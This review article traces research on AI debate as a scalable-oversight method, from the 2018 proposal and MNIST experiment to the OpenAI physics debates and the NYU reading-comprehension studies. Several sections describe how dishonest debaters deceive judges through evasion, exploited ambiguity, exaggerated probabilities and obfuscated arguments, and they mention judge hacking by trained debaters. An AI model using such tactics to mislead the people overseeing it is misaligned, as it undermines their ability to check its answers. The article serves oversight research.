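# Does debate between AIs help a weaker judge? How the experimental verdict has changed

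## What a debate experiment tests and how it is scored

Debate is one of several AI safety methods, together called scalable oversight, for supervising AI systems that know more or can do more than their supervisor. Two AI systems argue against each other about the answer to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the arguments and gives a verdict. From 2022 onwards, several research groups tested whether judges decide better with a debate than without one. They reached different conclusions, partly because they built and scored their experiments differently.

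Such methods are needed because of how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training then pushes the model towards outputs that score well. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when people cannot, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. This problem already occurs in ordinary work. Checking a solution in graduate-level physics requires a physicist, and checking a literature review takes more hours than most supervisors have.

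### The 2018 proposal

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, started from the observation that tasks differ in how hard they are to supervise. Some tasks a person can demonstrate, such as labelling a picture. Others a person cannot perform but can still assess, such as a simulated robot's backflip. Harder still are answers with a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. One could train a second system to point out flaws, but an alleged flaw may itself be mistaken, and so may the objection to it. Debate lets this exchange run until it reaches something the judge can decide. The simplest version of the game has five steps:

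1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and names a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (a zero-sum reward), so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who had stopped the game one move earlier would have wrongly chosen Alaska. The debaters follow a single line of argument to the point that decides the question, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice,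 such as beaches or average temperatures. A debater who abandons that line, for example by proposing Hawaii, loses.

Debate depends on the claim that, in this game, it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater who lies against a competent opponent will usually lose, and training should lead to a Nash equilibrium in which both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. In a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and not others. Later the same year, Leike, Krueger and colleagues asked in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) whether it holds for statements that nobody can easily fact-check, and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

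Irving and colleagues supported their hope with an analogy from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question q. Working alone, this judge can settle the problems in the class P. If one powerful system gives it a solution x to check, it can settle the problems in NP. If an opponent may then reply with y, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), that is, whether some claim x survives every reply y. When the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, a debate between perfect players can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. For example,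 suppose Alice states how many primes lie below some enormous number and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, the count for at least one half must be false, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits it in turn, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge tests. The judge can therefore catch a false total by doing some addition and checking one number. Irving and colleagues offered this only as an analogy, since it assumes players who never miss the best move, and no human judge is a fixed algorithm.

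### The digit experiment

Language models in 2018 could not hold a serious debate, so Irving and colleagues tried the game on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that they had trained to recognise a digit from six (or four) of its nonzero pixels, picked at random. The debaters saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels until the judge had six (or four). In the main version, both debaters committed to a digit before the first reveal, and the judge compared its scores for those two digits after the last. In a version harder for the honest debater, the liar made no commitment and won if the judge settled on any wrong digit.

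| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar not committed | Debate, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate figures are the share of images on which the honest debater won, averaged over who moved first. When the liar had to commit to a false digit, the experimenters played a separate game for each of the nine false digits and counted the image as lost if any lie succeeded, so a bad choice of lie could not inflate the honest debater's score. Even so, commitment raised that score by about 25 points with four pixels, because a liar who can change the story halfway has many more ways to avoid being caught.

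This experiment is weak evidence about supervising AI. The debaters were an untrained search procedure that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. They could choose pixels misleadingly but could not misstate a pixel's value. The comparison was also weak because random pixels are a poor guide to a digit, and a single helper who picked informative pixels might have raised the judge's accuracy without any debate. The rules also shaped which lies succeeded. The judge readily mistook a 5 for an 8, probably because the debaters could reveal only nonzero pixels, so the honest debater could not show the gap where an 8 would have a stroke. Still, the experiment set the form of most later work, and researchers returned to image games in 2026 to study training.

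### Giving the debaters an advantage

To test whether a judge can supervise a system more capable than itself, an experimenter needs such a system and must also know the right answers in order to score the judge. Irving and colleagues suggested getting around this with a hidden-information design, in which the debaters have a source that the judge cannot see, and their extra knowledge stands in for better thinking.

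For text, the usual source of questions is *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions on English texts that average about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Many of the texts are science-fiction stories. Paid writers read each text in full and wrote questions with four options. Five annotators then tried each question, with 40 seconds to look at the text and 5 more to answer. If most of them failed while readers with unlimited time agreed on the answer, the question went into a HARD subset of 3,360 questions. A skimmer cannot answer these, and presumably a judge who has seen only one convenient quotation cannot either. The majority vote of new readers with the full text was right on 93.5% of the whole set and 89.1% of the HARD subset.

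Debate researchers generally cut the four options to two, the correct one and the wrong one that readers found most tempting, so that guessing yields 50%. General knowledge does not help because the stories are fictional. Michael and colleagues asked their judges how likely each answer was to be correct before the debaters had argued, and in 91% of debates the judges gave probabilities between 45% and 55%. The debaters may quote from the story, and software marks a quotation as genuine if it matches the text word for word. These quotations serve as evidence for the judge, as the pixels do in the digit game. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, conceded that without such a check a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer was right, and the judge could not find out.

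The alternative is a capability gap, in which the judge and debaters see the same material but the debaters reason better. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models to judge debates between stronger ones on mathematics, logic and science questions that the judge could read in full. They argued that superhuman systems will probably differ from people in reasoning as well as in information, and that a test that only hides a document from the judge leaves out the difference in reasoning. This matters because a debater can quote a sentence the judge hasn't seen, but can't give the judge the ability to follow a proof. But a capability gap is harder to control, because a judge almost as strong as the debaters has little to learn from them, and a very weak judge may not be able to follow the argument.

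### What to compare debate with

Whether 75% accuracy after a debate is a good result depends on what the same judge would have scored without the debate. The simplest baseline is direct answering, in which the judge sees only the question and the answer options. When the debaters can read a passage hidden from the judge, direct answering is more or less guessing, and almost any honest help should beat it. The baseline is much harder to beat when the debaters are instead more capable than the judge, because the judge can work on the problem alone.

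Comparing debate with direct answering cannot show whether an opponent adds anything, since one adviser might have helped just as much. Michael and colleagues therefore introduced consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert, the consultant, who argues unopposed for one answer. In the assigned version, the experimenter chooses the consultant's answer and makes it false half of the time. They doubled the consultant's length limits so that the judge could receive as much text per round as from two debaters. They meant consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, where a person faces one persuasive system, cannot check it, and has no one to point out a falsehood.

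The even split gives consultancy the same 50/50 starting odds as a debate between a true and a false answer. It also means that a judge will score exactly 50% by believing every consultant. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, so a judge who always agrees will match the consultant's own accuracy. For the model that Kenton and colleagues used, that would have been 88% on questions with a source text. Debate also has an open version, in which one debater picks an answer and the opponent must defend the other. Researchers disagree about which version of consultancy is the fairer comparison.

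Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, added two stricter forms of consultancy. In ensembled consultancy, the judge hears a consultant for each answer on separate occasions, and the experimenter averages the verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases side by side, but neither consultant has seen the other's. Double consultancy gives the judge everything a debate does except rebuttal, so a difference between debate and double consultancy measures what rebuttal contributes.

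There remains the upper bound. In a hidden-information design it is the accuracy of a judge who may read the whole passage. With a capability gap there is no passage to hand over, and the experimenter has to take some other ceiling, such as the stronger model's own accuracy. Given a baseline and a ceiling, one can express the benefit of debate as a share of the distance between them:

share of the gap recovered = (debate − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

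*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) defined this measure, calling it "performance gap recovered", for a related experiment in which a weak model's labels are used to train a stronger model. A value of 0 means that debate did no better than the baseline, 1 means that it did as well as full access, and a negative value means that it did worse than the baseline.

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the model judge was right 48% of the time without help, 75.6% after a debate and 92.5% with the full story. Debate therefore recovered (75.6 − 48) / (92.5 − 48), or 62%, of the gap. If the baseline is instead the judge's 54% accuracy after consultancy, the share falls to 56%. The choice of ceiling can matter far more. The human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate. Khan and colleagues did not test humans with the full story, so they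 used the 89% that Pang and colleagues had measured, which puts the recovered share at 97%. But they expected the true ceiling to be higher, because they had kept only questions that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly. Pang's readers had also chosen among four options rather than two. If the ceiling is 100%, debate recovered 70% of the gap. A share of the gap is therefore hard to interpret without the raw accuracies.

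### How many verdicts are enough

Each verdict is right or wrong, so a standard formula gives the uncertainty in a judge's measured accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) presents it for tests of language models. If a judge gets a proportion p of n independent verdicts right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The standard error of the difference between two conditions is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate.

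With 100 verdicts per condition and accuracy near 75%, the standard error for each condition is √(0.75 × 0.25/100), or about 4.3 percentage points. The difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 6.1 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 12 points. If accuracy is 80% with debate and 70% with consultancy, the result is compatible with anything from a 22-point advantage for debate to a 2-point disadvantage. Quadrupling the number of verdicts only halves the width of the interval. A small study that finds "no significant benefit" is therefore weak evidence that debate has no benefit.

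Researchers can calculate in advance how many verdicts they need. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, includes this calculation and by default uses a normal approximation for two proportions. Under that approximation, a study needs about 100 verdicts per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 75% to 90%, about 250 for a rise from 75% to 85%, and about 1,100 for a rise from 75% to 80%.

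These figures assume independent verdicts, which are rare in experiments with human judges. Careful judges tend to be right more often than gullible ones, so a tenth verdict from the same person adds less information than a first verdict from someone new. Miller's correction for clustered data accounts for this. If every judge gives m verdicts, all in one condition, and any two verdicts by the same judge have a correlation of ρ, the interval widens by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). With a correlation of 0.1, the interval for 100 verdicts grows from 12 points to about 14 if they come from 20 judges, and to about 20 if they come from five. The effect was larger still when Miller applied the correction to a reading test with many questions on each passage, where the standard error was three times the uncorrected one.

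Human judges in debate research need training, and groups are small. Michael and colleagues worked with 19 people, who served as both debaters and judges. Khan and colleagues collected 953 human judgements in their final test, but these came from only 21 judges and 47 questions. Model judges can make many more judgements, but the number of questions still limits precision. Kenton and colleagues made about five million model calls but sampled 128 questions per task, so a comparison between conditions on a single task has a margin of error of up to 11 points either way, if the conditions are treated as independent.

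Researchers can narrow the interval by using the same questions in both conditions. They can then compare the scores question by question, so differences in difficulty largely cancel. By Miller's formula, a correlation of 0.5 between the two sets of scores would shrink the interval of 12 points to about 8.5. But with human judges and hidden passages, each question needs different judges in the two conditions, because someone who has already judged it knows something about the story.

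### Helping a judge and training a model

Judge accuracy is the natural measure if debate is meant to help somebody decide, but Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. The judge's verdict is a reward, and the debaters learn from it over many games. Once trained, the system can stop after step 2 and give its answer without a debate or a judge. Success would then mean that training had made the answers more truthful.

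Most experiments prompt existing models to debate, without training them, and measure how often the judge is right, on the reasoning that a judge who is often wrong will give the wrong rewards in training. Kenton and colleagues described their own results as a proxy for how useful debate would be in training. Judge accuracy can understate or overstate that usefulness. If the winner receives 1 and the loser −1, and the honest debater wins 75% of the time on every kind of question, then honesty earns 0.5 per debate on average and lying loses 0.5. Training therefore favours honesty even though a quarter of the verdicts are wrong. But if the 75% is an average across kinds of question, and the dishonest debater wins 60% of the time on some of them, training rewards lying on those. Training also changes the debaters, who may discover weaknesses in the judge that no untrained model had exploited.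 Winning through the judge's errors rather than by being right is called judge hacking.

Best-of-N sampling does more than prompting and is easier than training. The model produces N arguments, and a scorer keeps the one it rates highest. Khan and colleagues did this with N up to 16, choosing the most persuasive argument each time. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters, using the judge's expected confidence at the end of the debate as the reward. Because they assigned each debater its side, the models could learn to argue better for an answer but not to choose a better answer.

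## Early human experiments that found no benefit

After the digit experiment, researchers tested debate in words, with people in place of language models. An expert can stand in for the advanced AI system and a layperson for its supervisor. A team at OpenAI ran such debates in 2019 and 2020, and a group at New York University ran two larger experiments in 2022. The results disappointed both groups, although OpenAI wanted judges to be right nearly every time and the New York group only measured whether arguments raised accuracy.

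### Physics debates at OpenAI

*Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) described OpenAI's work of late 2019. The researchers settled on puzzles from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that require a firm grasp of concepts but little mathematics. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level will fall, stay the same or rise when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse one.

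The judge could read the whole problem, so the gap between judge and debaters was in capability. The team had also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but preferred physics because it made the judge deal with unfamiliar concepts. They avoided questions whose answer rested on observation alone. Videos showed the answer to one puzzle about slinkies, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could explain the behaviour, so there was little to debate.

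At first the debaters exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters. The team planned to test whether many online workers answered more accurately after reading the transcripts than they did before reading anything, or after reading a single explanation of a right or wrong answer. They dropped this plan, partly because the workers rushed. But the debates still failed with clever, motivated judges who could interact with the debaters and spent about an hour on a question.

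Barnes and colleagues then replaced the statistical comparison with a demanding target. Judges should choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They reasoned that debate can be trusted only if honesty has a large, systematic advantage, and that a large advantage is quicker to look for than a small one. But this choice limits what their experiments can show. They reported how debates went wrong but not how often, so it is unknown whether their judges did better with a debate than they would have alone.

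### How dishonest debaters won

Dishonest debaters often won by evasion. They ignored questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or answered with another question. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater asked what "density varying" meant and then changed the subject. Other dishonest debaters broke the problem down in a misleading way and made only true statements within that framework, so the honest debater attacked the framework and never presented a better one.

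The team responded by dividing the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters simultaneously present a short argument of two to four claims, then object to parts of the other's argument. Each may concede an objection or contest it. One contested objection becomes the topic of the next round, and the winner of the last round wins the debate. The judge should end up deciding one narrow claim, as in the example of counting primes.

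This structure made ambiguity more useful to the dishonest side. One debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that does not imply that the water spills over. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but the displacement does not change. The dishonest debater could use whichever meaning supported the claim being challenged. The honest debater had 250 characters to explain the trick, and the judge could not simply punish vagueness, because honest debaters are sometimes vague too.

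Barnes and colleagues therefore added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent taken when the opponent made a statement and didn't yet know where the debate would go. If the honest debater asks what "the iceberg" includes, the dishonest debater can commit to one meaning, which reveals the false claim, or answer inconsistently, which the honest debater can show to the judge. People, unlike AI systems, can't be copied, so the team devised substitutes, such as replaying the debate from the disputed statement. In the analogy with complexity theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions are far too long to write down.

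At the end of the following year, *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) listed more loopholes and the rules added to close them. Some debaters kept steering back to the same question so that the debate never finished, so the team made them give up a small part of their score to choose the next topic. Debaters could also win by exaggerating probabilities. If a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%, the exaggeration wins 98 times out of 100, because it looks better than the honest figure whenever the claim turns out true. The new rules therefore scored debaters on the accuracy of their stated probabilities, not only on wins, and penalized confident mistakes heavily. The team also accepted only judges who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

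### Obfuscated arguments

None of these rules dealt with what Barnes and Christiano called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can make a long argument in which neither debater can find the mistake, even though both know the conclusion is false.

In a simplified version of one of their examples, two debaters argue about whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is prime. A quick test proves that it is not, but neither debater can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, splits the range where its smallest factor would have to lie into two halves, and says that neither half contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these two statements is false but cannot tell which without making progress on factoring the number, and so has to challenge one half at random. The dishonest debater then splits that half in the same way. After ten splits there are 1,024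 intervals, and only one contains the factor. A debate that follows a single path therefore has a 1 in 1,024 chance of ending at the false statement. Otherwise, the dishonest debater ends up defending a true one.

If the judge rejected every long argument that the opponent said contained a hidden error, a dishonest debater could defeat a sound argument by making the same claim. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one debater vouches for and the other calls flawed, and almost every step the judge checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano admitted that the number example is easier than most, since a judge might learn that factoring is much harder than testing for primality and so not expect anyone to find the factor. They found no such clue in physics, where they could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying, and the honest arguments looked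 similar. Two of the honest arguments had reached about 30 steps with less than half written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater at the end of a branch.

To construct an obfuscated argument, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies the answer, and defends both statements by repeating the method. Each repetition gives the debater either something true to defend or another false premise to build on.

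The same difficulty can arise without any plan to deceive. Barnes once argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was sure that without friction both jets must reach equally far, since otherwise one could build a perpetual-motion machine. But she also had an argument from Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, that one jet would reach further, and she could not find the error in it. A judge might have accepted the perpetual-motion argument, but only by weighing two whole arguments against each other, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary.

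Real debaters are not the perfect players that the complexity analogy assumes, so Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for the debaters to find a single mistake, or robust enough that a few mistakes would not undermine it. This restriction is severe because an expert's confidence often comes from experience that the expert cannot turn into a short argument for a layperson. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the same gap for AI systems, whose short computations may have human-readable versions that are too long for them to produce. The size of the problem in practice is less certain, because Barnes and Christiano had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws in their physics arguments. Researchers later designed the prover-estimator debate protocol to prevent obfuscation, and have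 since tested it in training.

### One round of arguments

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, went back to using written texts and comparing results with a baseline. They hired 14 experienced freelance writers, who read passages from a draft of QuALITY. For each question, one writer argued for the correct answer and another for a tempting wrong one. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and included one to three quotations from the passage, each of up to 250 characters. Writers earned a bonus for every judge they convinced, and a larger one if they had defended the wrong answer, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The published dataset has 2,944 arguments, two for each of 1,472 questions, on 112 passages.

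The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had 90 seconds to look at the passage and any help they received, then up to 30 more to answer. Depending on the condition, they saw the passage alone, the passage with the snippets for both answers, or the passage with both the snippets and the arguments. Three workers judged each question in each condition. Workers rotated through the conditions but never judged the same question twice.

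Parrish and colleagues had picked each question's wrong option because it tempted readers in a hurry, readers with unlimited time, or both, and they broke the accuracies down by these three categories. In about half of the questions, the wrong option had tempted both kinds of reader.

| Readers tempted by the wrong option | Passage only | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
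| Both groups | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Unhurried readers only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets raised accuracy in every group, and adding the arguments lowered it again. About half of the questions are in the top row, so snippets raised overall accuracy by roughly five to eight points, and the arguments then lowered it by two or three.

In a later survey, judges who said they had read the snippets were more accurate than those who had not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Of the 91 judges who replied, 21 had ignored the arguments from the start or stopped using them because they found them misleading. Judges were slightly more likely to choose an answer with a longer argument, but this did not reliably lead them to the truth, because arguments for true answers were no longer than those for false ones.

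### Adding counter-arguments

The writers in this experiment had not responded to each other, so no one had pointed out the flaws in a false argument. Later that year, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttal in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. Ten freelance writers wrote counter-arguments to the existing arguments and could add more snippets. The researchers tried out 32 judges and kept the 16 most accurate. These judges had five minutes for each judgement and could consult the passage. They gave one answer after the opening arguments and another after the counter-arguments. In the comparison condition, they saw the snippets without the arguments.

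Judges could also abstain. At first the payments made abstaining worthwhile only for judges who were less than 60% sure of their answer. The researchers later raised this threshold to 75% because judges were overconfident.

| Judgement | Threshold for answering | Without arguments: correct / wrong | With arguments: correct / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| After opening arguments | 60% | 74.8% / 17.1% | 72.8% / 20.4% |
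| After counter-arguments | 60% | 74.8% / 17.5% | 72.2% / 20.7% |
| After opening arguments | 75% | 63.3% / 13.7% | 60.6% / 13.3% |
| After counter-arguments | 75% | 66.7% / 13.7% | 64.7% / 13.3% |

The remaining judgements were abstentions. With these excluded, judges who had seen the counter-arguments were right 77.7% of the time at the lower threshold, compared with 81.0% for judges who saw no arguments. At the higher threshold, both groups were right 83% of the time. An analysis of variance, which tests whether differences between conditions exceed the variation within them, found no significant effect of arguments, counter-arguments or the threshold.

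### What size of benefit the results exclude

Neither paper gives confidence intervals, but the size of the published dataset allows an estimate for the single-turn study. In each condition, three judges answered each of 1,472 questions, for a total of 4,416 verdicts. If all the verdicts are independent, the 95% interval for the difference between two conditions is plus or minus 1.9 points. If the three verdicts on a question count as one, it widens to plus or minus 3.2 points. Differences in skill between judges matter less than usual because the judges rotated through the conditions. Since the arguments lowered accuracy by two or three points, even the wider interval excludes a gain of more than about one point over snippets alone. If the ceiling is the 93.5% accuracy of Pang's readers, about 20 points above the judges with snippets, the arguments closed at most about a twentieth of the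 gap.

However, this conclusion depends on treating the snippets as part of the baseline. Arguments and snippets together raised accuracy by two to four points over the passage alone. Opposing advocates chose the snippets, each picking the evidence that best supported one answer. In the digit experiment, the debaters could only select evidence, and the judge still benefited. The single-turn study is therefore evidence against the value of the written arguments, but not against letting two opponents select the evidence. It also does not show that the opposition mattered, because no judges received snippets chosen by a single neutral reader.

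The two-turn study is much less precise. Parrish and colleagues did not report how many questions the judges answered, and the degrees of freedom in their analysis imply that it compared only 13 judges. If the effect of arguments varied between judges with a standard deviation of 10 points (an illustrative assumption), the 95% interval would be plus or minus 6 points. The results would then be compatible with a gain of about 3 points at the lower threshold and 6 at the higher one, but not with a gain of 10.

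### Why arguments might not have helped

The judges could look at the passage themselves, which left the debaters with less to contribute. In the single-turn study, judges with no help were right about two-thirds of the time. They could search the passage for words from the question, and reading arguments left less time to search. Two full-length arguments would take about 40 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, and the median judge with arguments finished in 57 seconds. Time pressure is not a complete explanation, because extending the limit from 60 to 120 seconds in a pilot made little difference to judges with arguments, and arguments still did not help in the follow-up, where judges had five minutes.

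The exchanges were also short, with at most one reply to each argument. A second turn may add little by itself, since Arnesen and colleagues later found that judges of debates between models trained to debate were equally accurate after one turn and after two. Neither result is strong evidence about debates that continue until the judge has no more questions. But the OpenAI debates were longer and more interactive, and they still failed to meet their target.

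The judges also could not ask the writers questions. In one published example, the question is what an alien ship's main concern is, and the false answer is that it must deliver its passengers to bounty hunters. The writer defending this answer quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the passengers arrived damaged, and inferred that the masters were probably bounty hunters. The opposing writer replied that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no quotation could prove that. A judge who could question the debaters might have asked for a passage that did mention them, and drawn the right conclusion when none was provided.

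More skilled debaters might also have changed the result. The writers were mostly freelancers with writing experience, often with degrees in subjects such as English, but the researchers did not require debating experience. When members of the team rated a sample of the work from 1 to 10, every type of argument averaged above 7, and counter-arguments for the correct answer averaged highest, at 7.9. Careless writing is therefore an unlikely explanation. But the raters scored each argument by whether they could think of a better one, and an experienced debater might have thought of better arguments that they missed. Some questions were also matters of interpretation, such as the mood of a story, where the raters found both answers defensible. Even perfect debaters might not have led a judge to the official answer on those questions.

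After the second study, Bowman (2022) said in the discussion of *A Small Negative Result on Debate* that his group was still optimistic about debate, but not for this task under such tight limits. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found a benefit using experienced debaters, longer exchanges, and judges who could ask questions but not open the passage. However, they had also replaced the snippet baseline with consultancy.

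## Expert human debaters and a judge who cannot read the passage

Michael and colleagues collected their data between February and August 2023. Their judges answered correctly after 84% of debates between people and 74% of consultancies with people. This was the first clear advantage for debate over another form of help on written questions, but it is based on 250 sessions and only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

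### Who took part and what they could see

The 19 participants all worked for New York University. Twelve were undergraduates on its debate team with at least a year of competitive experience, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal reasoning for six years. The same people also served as judges, so the "experts" in the paper's title were good at arguing and had read the story, but otherwise knew no more than the judge.

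The questions came from the HARD subset of QuALITY. The researchers kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so that a single quotation would seldom be enough to answer them. The stories averaged 27,700 characters, and nobody judged more than one question about the same story.

The judge began each debate by stating a probability for each answer. The debaters then wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and in later rounds they replied in turn. Each turn could contain up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotation. Software highlighted the quotations in yellow and listed them beside the transcript in the order they appear in the story. The judge saw a round only after both debaters had finished it, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay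 would have given them away.

After each round the judge could question the debaters or ask them to quote a particular part of the story. The judge then stated new probabilities, which the debaters could see. Only the judge could end the session. Consultancies worked the same way, except that the single consultant had twice the space. The judge knew which answer the consultant was defending but not whether it was correct.

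### How the scoring worked

The judge's score for a session was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who ends at 90% loses 0.15 points if right and 3.32 if wrong. Under this rule, judges do best on average by reporting what they really believe. The deduction for length stops them from simply asking for the whole story, one quotation at a time. At 90% confidence, another round is worth its cost if it is likely to raise the judge's confidence by about two points.

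Each debater's score was log₂ of the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer. There was no penalty for longer debates, because it would have given debaters who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly. Everyone earned an hourly wage regardless of score, and the only incentive to score well was a place on a leaderboard.

Irving and colleagues wanted judges to vote against any debater caught lying. Michael and colleagues dropped this rule because honest debaters sometimes misread the story. Their judges mostly punished obvious lies anyway, but in at least one debate the honest debater lied on purpose because it seemed the better tactic.

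### Accuracy, length and calibration

The researchers also ran sessions in which GPT-4 replaced the human debaters or consultant. People judged all four kinds of session.

| Session | Number | Accuracy | 95% interval | Rounds | Judge's average score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 79–90% | 2.7 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 65–83% | 4.0 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
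| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 69–87% | 3.8 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 71–89% | 4.2 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

The intervals in the table come from the standard formula and treat the verdicts as independent. On the same assumption, the interval for the difference between human debate and human consultancy is about 0 to 21 points. Michael and colleagues reported a p-value of 0.04. Their percentages imply 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies. One more wrong verdict in a debate would have raised the p-value to 0.06.

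Each judge gave several verdicts, but in a statistical model that allowed for differences between judges, consultancy still roughly halved the odds of a correct verdict (p = 0.049). The model could not correct for the order in which the work was done. The researchers developed consultancy only in June, when the participants had been debating for months, and the regular feedback sessions dealt mostly with how to handle consultants and GPT-4. Some of debate's advantage may therefore come from practice.

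Judges also differed in accuracy. The best two were right in all 36 debates they judged, while the others were right in about 80% of theirs. That gap of about 20 points is twice the gap between debate and consultancy.

After each session, the researchers asked the debaters whether the official answer was really correct. From the replies, they estimated that a perfect judge would agree with the official answer about 92.5% of the time. Debate closed 80% of the gap between guessing and this ceiling, and 54% of the gap between consultancy and the ceiling.

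Debates had 68% as many rounds as consultancies, but debaters wrote more per round, so the average debate was only about a tenth shorter in characters. The difference in quotation was larger. Debates revealed 3.5% of the story on average and consultancies 5.8%, so judges of debates did better despite seeing less of the text. Michael and colleagues suggested that a claim becomes more credible when an opponent could have refuted it and did not, whereas a consultant has to support every claim with evidence.

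The calibration error in the table is the average gap between judges' stated confidence and their actual accuracy, with final verdicts grouped into ten-point bands of confidence. Human debate had the lowest error, but there were fewer sessions of the other kinds, and chance inflates this measure more in small samples. Judges in every kind of session were overconfident at the top of the scale. Those who ended a human debate at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time.

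A judge who reported 50% at the start and stopped would have scored −1, better than the average for human consultancy. The deduction for length accounts for no more than about 0.2 points of that average. Even without it, the probabilities judges gave after a consultancy would have scored about the same as always reporting 50%, although three-quarters of the verdicts were right, because confident mistakes were penalized so heavily. This matters for training, where a judge's confidence may serve as the reward.

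### How judges went wrong

The researchers read every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged the causes, allowing several per session. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Cause | 25 wrong consultancies | 24 wrong debates |
|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | 13 | – |
| Honest side left out important evidence | 5 | 11 |
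| Judge missed a clear argument by the honest side | 5 | 9 |
| Dishonest side played on a false intuition | 6 | 7 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 2 | 6 |
| Honest side did not respond to the opponent | 0 | 5 |
| Judge changed sides and stopped at once | 1 | 2 |

One of the published examples shows the most common failure in consultancy. In the story *The Cool War*, a Russian spy named Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans, and the question is why. The correct answer is that he wants to use them as scapegoats for his own plans. The wrong answer is that he wants them to make trouble for the Americans, and Pashkov does tell the Cubans that his side favours "any disturbance close to the United States".

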